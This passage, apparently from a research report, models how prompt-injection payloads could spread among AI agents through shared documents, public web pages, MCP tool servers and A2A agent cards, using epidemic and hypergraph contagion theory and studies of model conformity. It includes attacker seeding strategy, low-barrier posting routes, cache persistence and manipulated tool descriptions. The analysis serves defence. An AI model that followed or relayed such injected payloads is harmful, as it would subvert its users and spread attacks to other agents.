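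Bodó and colleagues simulated people who each belonged to one household of five and one workplace of ten. With the cap c set to 10, no group could reach it, and the epidemic followed the same course as on an ordinary weighted network. Lower caps gave weaker epidemics. They chose the capped function for its simplicity and suggested fitting it to real data in future.

The model also calculates the risk from each group separately, then adds these risks together. With c = 1, an agent that finds the payload in two documents faces twice the risk of an agent that finds two copies in one document. A model that pooled all of an agent's contacts into one list would not capture this difference.

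Higham and de Kergorlay give an example of saturation that is close to a shared document. People can catch a disease from a door handle or water cooler that an infected person has touched, and once one person has contaminated it, further contamination matters less. They proved that an infection dies out under any such rule, where each additional infected member adds no more risk than the one before, if

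λ(W)·f′(0)·β/δ < 1.

Here β is the infection rate and δ is the recovery rate. The slope f′(0) measures how steeply the risk rises with the first infected member. W is the matrix of how many groups each pair of nodes shares, and λ(W) is its largest eigenvalue, which grows as nodes share more and larger groups.

If every agent uses three documents and every document has 20 users, λ(W) is 60, so the payload dies out when β is below δ/60. The proof also gives an upper bound on the expected time for this to happen. With 1,000 agents, β at half that threshold, and an average cleanup time of one day per affected agent, the bound is about 16 days.

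This condition guarantees extinction, but a payload might also die out at somewhat higher rates. *Master equation analysis of mesoscopic localization in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (St-Onge, Thibeault and colleagues, 2020) derives upper and lower bounds on the threshold, assuming independent exposure and random wiring. In the same example, these bounds place the threshold between 1/56 and 1/38 of δ, so the simpler condition is not much stricter than necessary.

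Saturation doesn't appear in the condition, because the condition depends on f only through its slope at zero. Saturation reduces how many agents an outbreak affects, but it matters little early on, when few documents have two affected authors. To check the condition, a company would need only the number of documents each pair of agents shares and estimates of the two rates.

Higham and de Kergorlay proved that when transmission requires two infected members, the infection is certain to die out at up to twice the rate, or a thirtieth of δ in the example. Above that, the outcome can depend on how many agents are infected at the start.

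### Reinforcement and tipping points

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, combined ordinary pairwise infection with a group effect. In their simplest version, people meet in pairs and in groups of three. Each infected contact can infect a person separately, and if both other members of a group of three are infected, there is an additional chance. If ρ is the share of people infected and time is measured in average recovery times, then

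dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + λ_Δρ²(1 − ρ).

The first term is recovery. The second is pairwise infection, where λ is the average number of people that one infected person would infect through pairs alone in an otherwise healthy population. The third is the group effect, with strength λ_Δ. It contains ρ² because both other members of the group must be infected, so it is negligible when few people are infected.

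If λ_Δ is 1 or less, the infection dies out when λ is below 1, and the share infected rises gradually from zero as λ increases past 1. If λ_Δ is greater than 1, the infection can also persist when λ is between 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ and 1, but only if enough people have it to begin with. This is called bistability, because the population can settle in either of two stable states under the same conditions.

For example, with λ_Δ = 2.5 and λ = 0.75, the tipping point is 20% of people infected. An infection that starts below that level dies out, and one that starts above it settles at 50%. In simulations with 2,000 people and λ_Δ = 2.5, infections within the bistable range died out when 1% of people were infected at the start and persisted when 40% were. Iacopini and colleagues found the same two outcomes using contact data from a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school.

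For agents, bistability would make an outbreak harder to stop than to prevent. In the example, keeping λ below 1 prevents a single affected agent from starting an outbreak. Once half the agents are affected, operators would have to lower λ below 0.66 or clean up enough agents at once to bring the affected share below the tipping point.

A payload that always needs two authors has no pairwise effect, so λ = 0. According to the equation, it can then persist only if λ_Δ is at least 4. With λ_Δ = 5, it would have to start in at least about 28% of the agents. The 2024 review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* likewise reports a finding that infections can take off gradually only if there are enough pairwise interactions.

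These percentages apply when everyone mixes evenly, which is a poor description of how a company shares documents. Two affected agents out of 10,000 are far below any of these tipping points. But if both write to the same 20-user document, they are 10% of its users and can start an outbreak there.

Uneven contacts also make tipping points less likely. *The effect of heterogeneity on hypergraph contagion models* (Landry and Restrepo, 2020) studies a similar model in which people differ in how many pairwise links they have. When one infected member is enough for a group to transmit, groups lower the threshold, and a group of m members contributes in proportion to m − 1. When all the other members must be infected, groups leave the threshold set by pairwise links unchanged and can only create bistability below it.

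For groups of three, where people with more links also belong to more groups, bistability requires a group infection rate above

γ⟨k³⟩⟨k⟩² / ⟨k²⟩³,

where γ is the recovery rate and k the number of pairwise links. If everyone has the same number of links, this equals the pairwise threshold. In the earlier example, where 99% of nodes have 3 links and 1% have 103, it is about 3.3 times the pairwise threshold. The likely reason is that hubs spread the infection through pairs before the group effect has much chance to matter. This is hardly reassuring, since the same hubs also lower the pairwise threshold.

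### Where the affected agents are

*Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs* (St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues, 2021) uses a more flexible rule. When i members of a group are infected, each of the others becomes infected at the rate λi^ν, where λ is the rate for a single infected member. With ν = 1, exposures are independent. With ν = 2, two infected members transmit at four times the rate of one, and as ν approaches zero, infected members beyond the first add almost nothing to the rate. The paper's equations track how many members of each group are infected, so they capture local outbreaks that a population-wide average misses.

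Bistability in this model requires more than mild reinforcement. If everyone belongs to three groups of four, ν has to exceed about 1.91, and the threshold is higher if people differ a lot in how many groups they belong to.

St-Onge and colleagues also compared ways of choosing whom to infect first. With strong enough reinforcement, concentrating the first cases in well-chosen groups worked better than picking well-connected individuals. The 20-user documents show why. If 20 affected agents each write to a different document, they cause 38 new cases on the first day under independent exposure or saturation, and none under reinforcement. If they work in pairs in ten documents, they cause 34 under independent exposure and 18 under saturation or reinforcement. An attacker would therefore want to spread affected agents across documents if one copy is enough to affect another agent, and to group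 them if it takes two.

### Spread that lives in the largest groups

Even without reinforcement, an infection can survive in a few large groups while remaining rare elsewhere. *Social confinement and mesoscopic localization of epidemics on networks* (St-Onge, Thibeault and colleagues, 2020) calls this mesoscopic localization. It happens when the largest groups can sustain the infection internally but have too few links to other groups to spread it through the whole network.

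If exposures are independent, a group can sustain an infection by itself roughly when its size times the infection rate per pair exceeds the recovery rate. If that infection rate is 0.004 per day and cleaning up an agent takes one day on average, the group needs about 250 users. In a company where most documents have ten users and agents rarely use more than one document, there could be almost no affected agents outside one or two very large channels, and a random sample of agents might miss the outbreak.

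St-Onge and colleagues tested the effect of banning groups above a certain size, so that people meet in smaller ones instead. In one simulated network, groups had up to 100 members and the infection was concentrated in the largest. Banning the largest groups protected the people who would have met in them, but hardly changed infection in the large groups that remained. The epidemic collapsed only when the limit fell below about 25 members. A company that splits up its biggest channel might therefore see little improvement elsewhere and wrongly conclude that splitting channels doesn't work.

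This effect depends on members of large groups having more contacts. St-Onge and colleagues also let the infection rate between two members fall with group size. If it falls in inverse proportion to size, each member's total exposure stays about the same, and the infection no longer concentrates in the largest groups. The rate does not fall this way for a document that every agent reads in full. In a busy channel where agents read only the latest 20 messages, it probably falls in close to inverse proportion, because each author's messages soon scroll out of view.

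St-Onge and colleagues found in the 2021 work that large groups can also remove a tipping point. When the largest groups start to sustain an infection at a low rate, total infection rises gradually as more groups sustain it, even if reinforcement would otherwise have produced a jump.

### How models respond to agreeing answers

The most direct evidence on which rule fits agents comes from tests of conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to fill a blank in a sentence, first alone and then after seeing the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants. Of the two words being compared, the participants all gave the one the model had chosen less often. The researchers ran each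 version 100 times and measured how much more often the model chose that word.

When participants gave a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted, one participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. The effect increased with the number of participants up to five, then barely changed. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Words with a very different meaning from the model's favourite gained almost nothing, however many participants gave them.

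The average combines very different questions, so the saturating rule it suggests may not hold for each one. An increase of 22 points could mean that every question shifts by 22 points, or that about a fifth of them shift completely and the rest do not change. Some questions show strong reinforcement. When asked to describe the view from a summit, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but did so 9% of the time after one participant and 99% after two. If the two exposures had acted independently, the last figure would have been about 17%.

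On other questions, adoption eventually fell with more repetition. GPT-6 Sol chose "indiscriminate" over "wanton" 64% of the time after two participants had used it, but only 29% after ten had. No rule in which risk never falls as the number of copies grows can reproduce that drop.

An average response can rise smoothly even when every agent has the same threshold. *Universal nonlinear infection kernel from heterogeneous exposure on higher-order networks* (St-Onge, Sun and colleagues, 2021) showed this for a disease that people catch only above a minimum dose. If exposure times vary widely enough, the overall risk rises smoothly as a power of the share infected. Agents that respond only after reading several copies, but read very different amounts of a document, could produce a similarly smooth curve.

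An earlier test, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), varied the size of the majority among six other agents. Llama3-70B conformed 32.6% of the time with a majority of three and 69.9% with six, in a set-up designed to make it doubt the others. But Qwen2-72B's conformity fell from 39.9% with a majority of five to 30.0% with six, in a set-up where the others had earlier been right. Because the total stayed at six, a smaller majority also meant more dissent, so the test can't separate the effects of extra support and dissent.

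Who agrees also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a clear right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when told to reason first. Without that instruction, the rate was 16.4% when arbitrary labels put the peers in the model's own group and 4.2% when the labels put them in a different group. A hypergraph model would therefore need to represent which users of a document an agent regards as part of its own group, as well as how many users are affected.

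Soffer and colleagues also tested whether one dissenting peer with the right answer reduces conformity. In the classic experiments on people, such a dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a dissenter from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. If agents respond to documents as these models responded to peers, adding one correction beside a payload may be much less effective than deleting the payload.

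Tests with a single group size provide little information about transmissibility. If the 13.3% effect came from seven independent exposures, one peer would have about a 2% effect. If the effect saturates with the first peer, one peer would have the full 13.3% effect, more than six times as much. Testing one, two and five peers on the same questions would narrow this range considerably.

These results suggest that a plausible suggestion often gains a lot from a second or third source but little from more, while an implausible one may gain nothing from repetition. A payload written like an ordinary project note could therefore benefit from having several authors. But a strict two-author rule can't be right for every payload, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some spread through meetings with a single affected agent.

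Applying this to shared documents still requires a large extrapolation. All three conformity tests put other participants' answers directly into a prompt and recorded only the model's answer. They didn't vary how many affected documents an agent retrieved, or measure whether it wrote the text anywhere else. Repetition could make an agent more likely to believe a claim but no more likely to copy it, in which case reinforcement would mislead more agents without helping the payload spread.

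## Public web pages read by browsing agents

A public web page can connect agents with unrelated owners, whereas the users of a shared document usually belong to one organisation. An agent may open a page because its user supplied the address, another page linked to it, a search returned it, or training made the model favour that site.

Search is the easiest of these routes to measure. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked small OpenAI and Google models 651 questions about home internet providers and recorded their searches. The OpenAI model turned each question into about four queries, received 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. The model's prior knowledge also affected what it searched for and cited. In 28% of its queries, it added a brand the user hadn't named. Of its citations,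 47% went to websites it also recommended when it couldn't search, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

A page can therefore have many links pointing to it, or many human visitors, without many agents reading it.

### Links and human visits

Early researchers concluded that links between web pages follow a power law. In *Graph structure in the web*, Broder, Kumar and colleagues analysed 203 million pages from 1999 and reported that the share of pages with k incoming links fell as k^−2.1. They inferred this only from a straight line on logarithmic axes. In 2014, Meusel, Vigna and colleagues applied the stricter test of Clauset and colleagues to 3.5 billion pages and 128.7 billion links in *Graph Structure in the Web*. They rejected the power law because the p-value was zero to within 0.01, and the best power-law fit covered only 0.4% of pages. The distribution may still have a heavy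 tail.

The result changed when *The Graph Structure in the Web* (2015) merged all the pages of each domain into one node. The incoming links then passed the test for a power law, with an exponent of 2.40, but the fitted tail held only about 6,400 of the 43 million domains. *Analysis of the Web Graph Aggregated by Host and Pay-Level Domain* (2018) raises the possibility that such power laws come from the merging or the crawling rather than from the web itself.

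Many links also come from within a site. *BUbiNG* (2016), which describes a web crawler, found that sites' links to their own front pages largely shape the tail of the distribution of incoming links per page. If a million pages on a site have a "home" button, the site's front page has a million incoming links even if no other site links to it.

Links matter to an agent that clicks from page to page, but many pages are unreachable or many clicks away. In the 2012 crawl that Meusel and colleagues used, only 48% of random pairs of pages had a path of links from the first to the second, and those paths averaged about 13 clicks. Links may also affect search. When Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, Gemini cited pages more often if more websites linked to them, but ChatGPT cited them hardly more often.

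Human visits are concentrated on a small number of sites. Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, used data from several hundred million Chrome users. On Windows computers, one site received 17% of all page loads, six sites received 25%, and the top 10,000 received about 70%.

A site's popularity is a poor guide to whether agents read it. The most popular sites included Google, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and Roblox, and an agent researching a question has little reason to open most of them. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI search tools cite less popular sites than ordinary search returns. The median site cited by Perplexity's Sonar model ranked 5,647th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary search.

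### What AI search tools cite and fetch

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI search products the same 120 questions in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The table shows six of the products.

| Product | Citations per question | Most-cited domain | Its share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 12.1 | Baijiahao | 20.0% |
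| Doubao | 14.5 | Toutiao | 13.6% |
| Qwen | 6.5 | Baidu | 10.1% |
| Perplexity | 10.0 | YouTube | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | 12.6 | Wikipedia | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek | 8.1 | Taobao/Tmall | 3.1% |

The top 20 domains received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Part of the difference is due to ownership, since about a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to sites of its parent company, Baidu. That is almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other products.

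Western products look more alike. In a June test, *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that the top ten domains' share of citations ranged from 28.6% for ChatGPT to 33.8% for Google. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while most of the 7,675 domains appeared once or twice.

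Citation results for the same brand can differ widely. Perplexity cited sources in every answer that Liu and colleagues collected from its consumer product, but in only 4% of those that Chen and Koudas collected through its programming interface. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reported that Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses, but in March 2026 Grok averaged 52 citations per question. The questions also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the variation is due to the product. A citation rate is of little use unless it is reported with the date, the questions and the product version.

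Citations also omit most of the pages a model reads. In Chen and Koudas's test, the OpenAI model cited about 3 of every 26 pages it read. A payload can take effect as soon as a model reads it, even if the model never cites the page. The OpenAI model often consulted Reddit threads but rarely cited them. At the same search rank, a thread's odds of being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages. Citation counts may therefore understate how much user-written text reaches an agent.

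Server logs record each time an AI tool fetches a page, but the number of fetches can be higher or lower than the number of readers. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* by putting pages with unique codes on their own servers and asking AI services about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question, so one fetch can serve many readers. But xAI also sent a median of six requests per question and labelled them as coming from ordinary browsers, so a site owner might not recognise them as an AI tool's.

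It is hard to compare products using one site's logs. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made almost all of the verified assistant fetches on one site in autumn 2026, while Claude made under 0.2%. Claude may have fewer users who ask about that site, but it may also reuse pages more. No request in Perplexity's name passed verification, so the logs can't show how often Perplexity read the site.

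All of these figures are for tools that search and fetch. An agent that operates a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, may visit different pages. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded unsolicited visits to test sites over four months and found mainly scrapers, crawlers and security scanners. Browsing agents have little reason to visit a test site, so this is only weak evidence that they are rare.

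### Same site, different pages

Two agents that use the same website may never read the same text. The Jaccard index measures overlap as the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. Suppose two agents each read one page on Wikipedia, one on Reddit, one on GitHub and one on a site that the other doesn't visit. They share three of five domains, an overlap of 0.6. If the Wikipedia page is the only one they both read, they share one of seven pages, an overlap of 0.14.

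Real products show similar gaps. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compared the sources that the same product cited in its app and on its website. The average overlap for Qwen was 0.19 by domain and 0.014 by page. For Tencent Yuanbao, it was 0.30 by domain and 0.10 by page. *Scoring With the Engine* found that, across four Western products, 89.0% of domains and 96.4% of pages appeared in only one product's answers.

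Chen and Koudas found that 87% of the variation in how often AI tools cite web pages was between pages of the same website and only 13% between websites, so knowing a page's website does little to predict how often it is cited. The frequently cited pages also change over time. For ChatGPT, two fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the within-website variation.

An agent may read different pages when it is asked the same question again. When Chen and Koudas ran their questions twice on the same day, the pages the OpenAI model cited overlapped by 15%, because it wrote new search queries each time. Perplexity seems more consistent. In *Ask Again* (2026), Perplexity used the same query every time in 298 of 400 sets of repeated questions, while ChatGPT did so in 2. Agents that repeat a query are more likely to receive the same pages, so a payload on one of those pages could reach more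 of them.

Counting by site can make a harmless payload look explosive. Suppose 100,000 agents each read one thread a day on a forum with 1,000 threads. A payload works on 0.5% of its readers, each affected agent posts it once, and moderators remove each post after a day. The branching number depends on how the model represents the forum:

| Model of the forum | Mean readers per post | Branching number |
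|---|---|---|
| One page that everyone reads | 100,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 equally popular threads | 100 | 0.5 |
| Ten threads with half the readers and half the posts | About 2,525 | 12.6 |

The first model exaggerates spread a thousandfold compared with the second. Assuming that all threads are equally popular can also be a serious mistake. In the third model, the ten busiest threads have 5,000 readers each and receive posts in proportion to their readership. If posts were spread evenly across all the threads, the branching number would fall back to 0.5, however unevenly agents read. An estimate for a real forum would therefore need both the number of agents that read each thread and the number that post there.

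### Pages that visitors can change

An agent could leave a payload for the next visitor in a comment, forum thread, wiki page, code issue or product review. It can't leave one on a page that only the owner can change, such as a bank's home page, so that page is at most a common source for its visitors.

It isn't always obvious who controls the text on a site. A shop controls its product descriptions, while customers write the reviews beneath them. An owner may also republish visitors' text, for example in an automatic summary of reviews. If the owner uses an agent to update the site, that agent can bring in a payload from elsewhere.

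Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of each product's ten most-cited domains, and 12.7 of its top 20. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. The barriers to both were low or medium on 15 platforms, and posts appeared within minutes or without a visible delay on 18.

These are counts of domains, and they probably overstate how much of the content AI tools read can be written by visitors. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that official, news and specialist sites received 79% of Perplexity's citations and 88% of ChatGPT's. Both findings can be true because a company may host its official documentation on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue but only the company can change the documentation.

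The sources cited also depend on the subject. In the test by Allaham and Diakopoulos, government sites received 33.0% of the citations to the top 25 domains, and social media received 8.8%. For questions about internet providers, Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations. An agent that compares products is therefore likely to read more text from strangers than one that looks up a vaccine schedule.

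How a tool fetches a page also determines which visitors' text it receives. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested read content that appears only after the page runs JavaScript code. Many comment sections load this way, so these services would miss them, but an agent with a full browser could read them. xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page, so it would miss the end of a very long thread.

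Agents may still read a payload after it has been deleted from a page. Chen and colleagues found that answers could reflect an old version of a page for 30 minutes to a day or more. If a service fetches a thread in the ten minutes before a moderator removes a post, it may keep serving that post to other users for the rest of the day. A site can set an expiry time for copies of its pages, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored this setting.

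A forum could instead use robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to ask AI tools not to read its user-written pages. Of the three companies' fetchers, only Anthropic's requested the file. Blocking agents from posting would be more reliable and would still let them read the pages.

### How much agents write

Most agents that look something up have no reason to post anything, and many have no account to post from. The share of agents that post can matter more than the number of readers. In the forum with ten busy threads, the branching number of 12.6 assumes that every affected agent posts, and it falls below 1 if fewer than about 8% do. Posting rates from Moltbook, the forum built for agents, are a poor guide to this share because its agents are there to post.

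Requirements for an email account, phone verification or minimum karma would stop some agents from posting, but not one working in a browser where its user is already logged in. That agent would still be subject to the daily posting limits that Liu and colleagues found on several platforms.

The amount of AI-written text on the web roughly indicates how much of an agent's reading could come from other agents. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least central domains, which include small businesses and personal sites, and 11.6% on the most central, with centrality measured by the links between domains.

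Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the pages that AI search tools cited. It classified about 16% of the pages it could read as AI-generated, with shares ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, since the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites known for AI-written text.

Agents that visit and post on public pages probably wrote only a small part of the AI text there. A plumber's home page written with a chatbot, for example, counts as AI text, but visiting agents can't add to it. The AI text was also mostly on sites that the tools rarely cite, and the 25 most-cited domains supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages.

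## Tool servers and agent-to-agent protocols

An agent with no public forum account may still be able to add a ticket to its company's issue tracker through a tool server that its operator has connected it to. The dominant open standard for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to other agents.

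### An MCP connection

Suppose a user asks an assistant to report a software bug. The application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to the bug tracker's MCP server, and the two agree on a protocol version and the features they will use. The host then requests the server's list of tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Each tool has a name, an input specification and usually a plain-language description. The host gives these to the model, which chooses a tool and writes the inputs, here the title and text of the bug report. The host sends the inputs to the server as a call and adds the result to the model's context.

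A server's tool descriptions enter the agent's context before the agent calls any tool, so connecting to the server is enough to create a read link. Calling a tool also creates a write link if the server keeps the text the agent sends where other agents can find it. The agent then reads the result of the call, which may include text from strangers, such as other users' comments on a bug report.

The server can also start an exchange. It may ask the host's model to generate text, as Acharya and Gupta (2026) point out in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. The model then reads the server's text and sends its own back. Servers can announce that their tools have changed (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*), so the description an agent reads today may differ from the one its user approved last month.

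### An A2A exchange

A2A connects one agent to another. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the steps. A company publishes its agent's name, description and skills in a file called an agent card, at a standard web address. Another agent, the client, fetches the card, and the card's free text enters the client's context. If the client's model selects the advertised agent, the client sends it a task, which normally enters that agent's context. The result then enters the client's context.

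A client that delegates a single task to another agent sends text to that agent and receives text back. An MCP call reaches another model only if the server uses one or lets other agents read what it stores.

A client can ask a separate model to check each card first. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as checkers on artificial cards, and the models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulated ones.

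Even when an agent accepts a misleading message, the message may have no further effect. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran 975 pairs of tasks over A2A and two similar protocols, each pair consisting of a malicious and a harmless version of the same task. The misleading text's rate of achieving its immediate aim was often 90% or higher. The share of these successes that affected the task's outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%, depending on the model and type of risk. For example, an agent that receives a false payment approval may submit the payment, or it may check the approval and hold the payment. Estimating transmissibility from accepted messages alone could therefore give a figure many times too high, especially since a payload also has to make the agent pass it on.

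### Four kinds of hub

A "popular tool server" could mean any of four kinds of hub, which carry different things: a package that many people install, an address that many agents call, a directory or gateway through which agents find or reach tools, or a company whose machines run many servers.

| Hub | What it can carry |
|---|---|
| Package with many private copies | Updates from the publisher to the copies |
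| Remote endpoint without shared records | The operator's text to every caller |
| Remote endpoint with shared records | The operator's text, and callers' text to others who can read the same records |
| Directory | Developers' descriptions to the people and agents that search it |
| Gateway | Text between its users and all the servers behind it |
| Hosting provider | Normally no text of its own, but an outage or break-in can affect every server it runs |

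*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes local servers as private processes that run with the user's own permissions. If 10,000 people install the same calculator, a payload sent to one copy has no route to the others. But the copies get their updates from the same publisher, and updates can be frequent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 released versions of 515 servers, or about 18 each. The publisher is therefore a common source of exposure for every agent whose copy updates.

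A private copy can also connect its agent to a shared service. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that send email through Gmail. Whether two agents using these tools can pass a payload to each other by mail depends on whether their mail connects them, directly or through other agents, and not on whether they use the same tool.

Agents also help write the packages. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, looked for traces of AI coding tools in the first month of each server's development and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If a payload led a coding agent to alter a tool's description, every agent that installed the next version, perhaps thousands of them, could read the altered description. A maintainer could prevent this by reviewing the change before releasing it.

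Which callers share records matters more than how many callers a remote endpoint has. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,973 live remote servers. About 30% used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let software act on an account, and 29% used fixed keys or tokens. When each user links a separate account, thousands of agents can call the same endpoint without seeing one another's data.

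The other 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Any agent that connected could read these records, but agents would also need a way to add to them to relay a payload.

Suppose 10,000 agents use one ticket service. Of these, 9,000 work in teams of ten, with one workspace per team, and the other 1,000 share a single workspace. If all agents write tickets equally often, the average ticket is visible to 109 agents, including its author. Treating the service as a single board would overstate that average as 10,000, and treating it as a collection of ten-agent teams would understate it as 10, because a tenth of the tickets are visible to 1,000 agents.

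### Gateways and hosting

A gateway can be a useful place to filter payloads because one check protects every agent behind it. It can also hide the tools from outside inspection. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 remote endpoints from two directories and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login, including 53 of the 56 hosted on Smithery, one of the directories. Sohail could scan the tool descriptions of only seven servers, and found no hidden instructions.

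Sohail also measured how concentrated the hosting was and found that Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 reachable servers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.736. It equals 1 when one company has the whole market, and US antitrust guidelines treat markets above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

Much of this comes from the sampling, since 56 of the 76 servers shared one Smithery domain. If that whole domain was on Cloudflare, as seems likely from the counts, Cloudflare carried nine of the other 20 servers, and the index for those 20 was about 0.28. Sohail dates the data to June 2025, so the shares may have changed since.

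Even an index of 1 would be weak evidence of contagion risk, because two tool servers on the same network don't normally read each other's data. The concentration matters mainly because an outage at the provider, or an attacker who gains control of it, could affect many servers at once.

### Counting servers

In 2025, Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six directories and kept 8,401 valid projects: 8,060 servers and 341 clients. More than half of the listings were invalid or of little value, such as placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. Among the valid servers, 21.9% had gone more than a year without an update.

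Tang and colleagues' map, from October 2026, includes 124,267 unique servers from 17 directories. Their software extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code. The number of servers is about 15 times the 2025 figure, but the two studies covered different directories and applied different filters. In the five directories that both covered, the raw number of listings roughly tripled, from about 48,000 to 142,000. Glama listed eight times as many servers as before, while MCP.so listed 14% more.

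These totals include many servers that few agents may ever use but omit closed-source and remote-only servers. Internet scans find some of the remote ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 21,000 exposed MCP endpoints in May 2026. Its own scan confirmed 464 servers, of which 193 were unreachable about three days later. Many remote servers may therefore disappear before a payload stored on them reaches many agents, although heavily used servers probably last longer.

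None of these counts includes how many agents use each server, so they can't supply a degree distribution.

### Downloads and stars as measures of degree

Stein's study comes closer to measuring use. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, with monthly downloads for 3,854 of the servers from npm and PyPI, the main public stores for JavaScript and Python packages. Downloads were very uneven:

| Store | Share of top 1% (13 servers) | Share of top 10% |
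|---|---|---|
| npm | 79.3% | 93.1% |
| PyPI | 42.9% | 74.5% |

These shares put a lower limit on the second moment. The top 1% of npm servers average 79.3 times the mean number of downloads and account for 79.3% of all downloads. The server behind a randomly chosen download therefore has, on average, at least 0.793 × 79.3, or about 63, times the mean. For PyPI, the lower limit is about 18 times the mean.

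The download shares are not enough to tell whether the tail follows a power law or a lognormal distribution. A pure power law that matched the share of npm's top 1% would have an exponent of about 2.05 and give the top 10% about 89% of downloads. A lognormal would give them about 97%, and the real figure lies between the two. PyPI's figure also lies between the 65% expected from a power law and the 81% expected from a lognormal. This is a rough check at best, because each registry's top 1% contains only 13 servers.

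A download is an installation, and most installations create a private copy. For example, agents with their own copies of Playwright, a Microsoft browser-control tool that is one of the packages behind the recent growth, share text only if they open the same pages or use some other common resource. Download counts therefore can't be treated as the degrees of resources that agents can both read and write. If they could, such an uneven distribution would imply a very low epidemic threshold.

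Downloads are also a poor measure of how many agents use a server. A team that installs a server on 100 new virtual machines every day adds about 3,000 downloads a month, while a company where 3,000 people installed it last year and never updated adds none. Stein's figures leave out cached copies and most remote use, including ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

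Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, are a partial check on the download counts. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, so download counts appear to overstate the use of developers' tools. Similar shares for broad categories are also weak evidence that downloads rank individual servers correctly.

GitHub stars, which people use to bookmark or endorse a project, are a worse measure of use. Tang and colleagues report a median of two stars for projects that offer at least one tool with no alternative, and one for the rest. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) finds that most servers have between 0 and 100 stars. Ranking by stars barely distinguishes the many servers that have only one or two. A star also doesn't show whether an agent uses the server, and many private or remote servers have no public project to star.

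Download counts can therefore roughly indicate how many copies might receive a publisher's update. For a tool with shared records, the branching number depends on how many agents can write to and read the same records, which neither downloads nor stars measure.

Stein's data suggest that agents are gaining more write access. Tools that change something, such as a file or a web form, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. These include tools that edit private files, so not all of them let agents write to shared resources.

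### What makes a tool a hub

Official servers, those published by registered companies, supplied about 5% of the tools in Stein's data but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Users may trust familiar names, find those servers first or prefer better software, but the download figures can't separate these causes.

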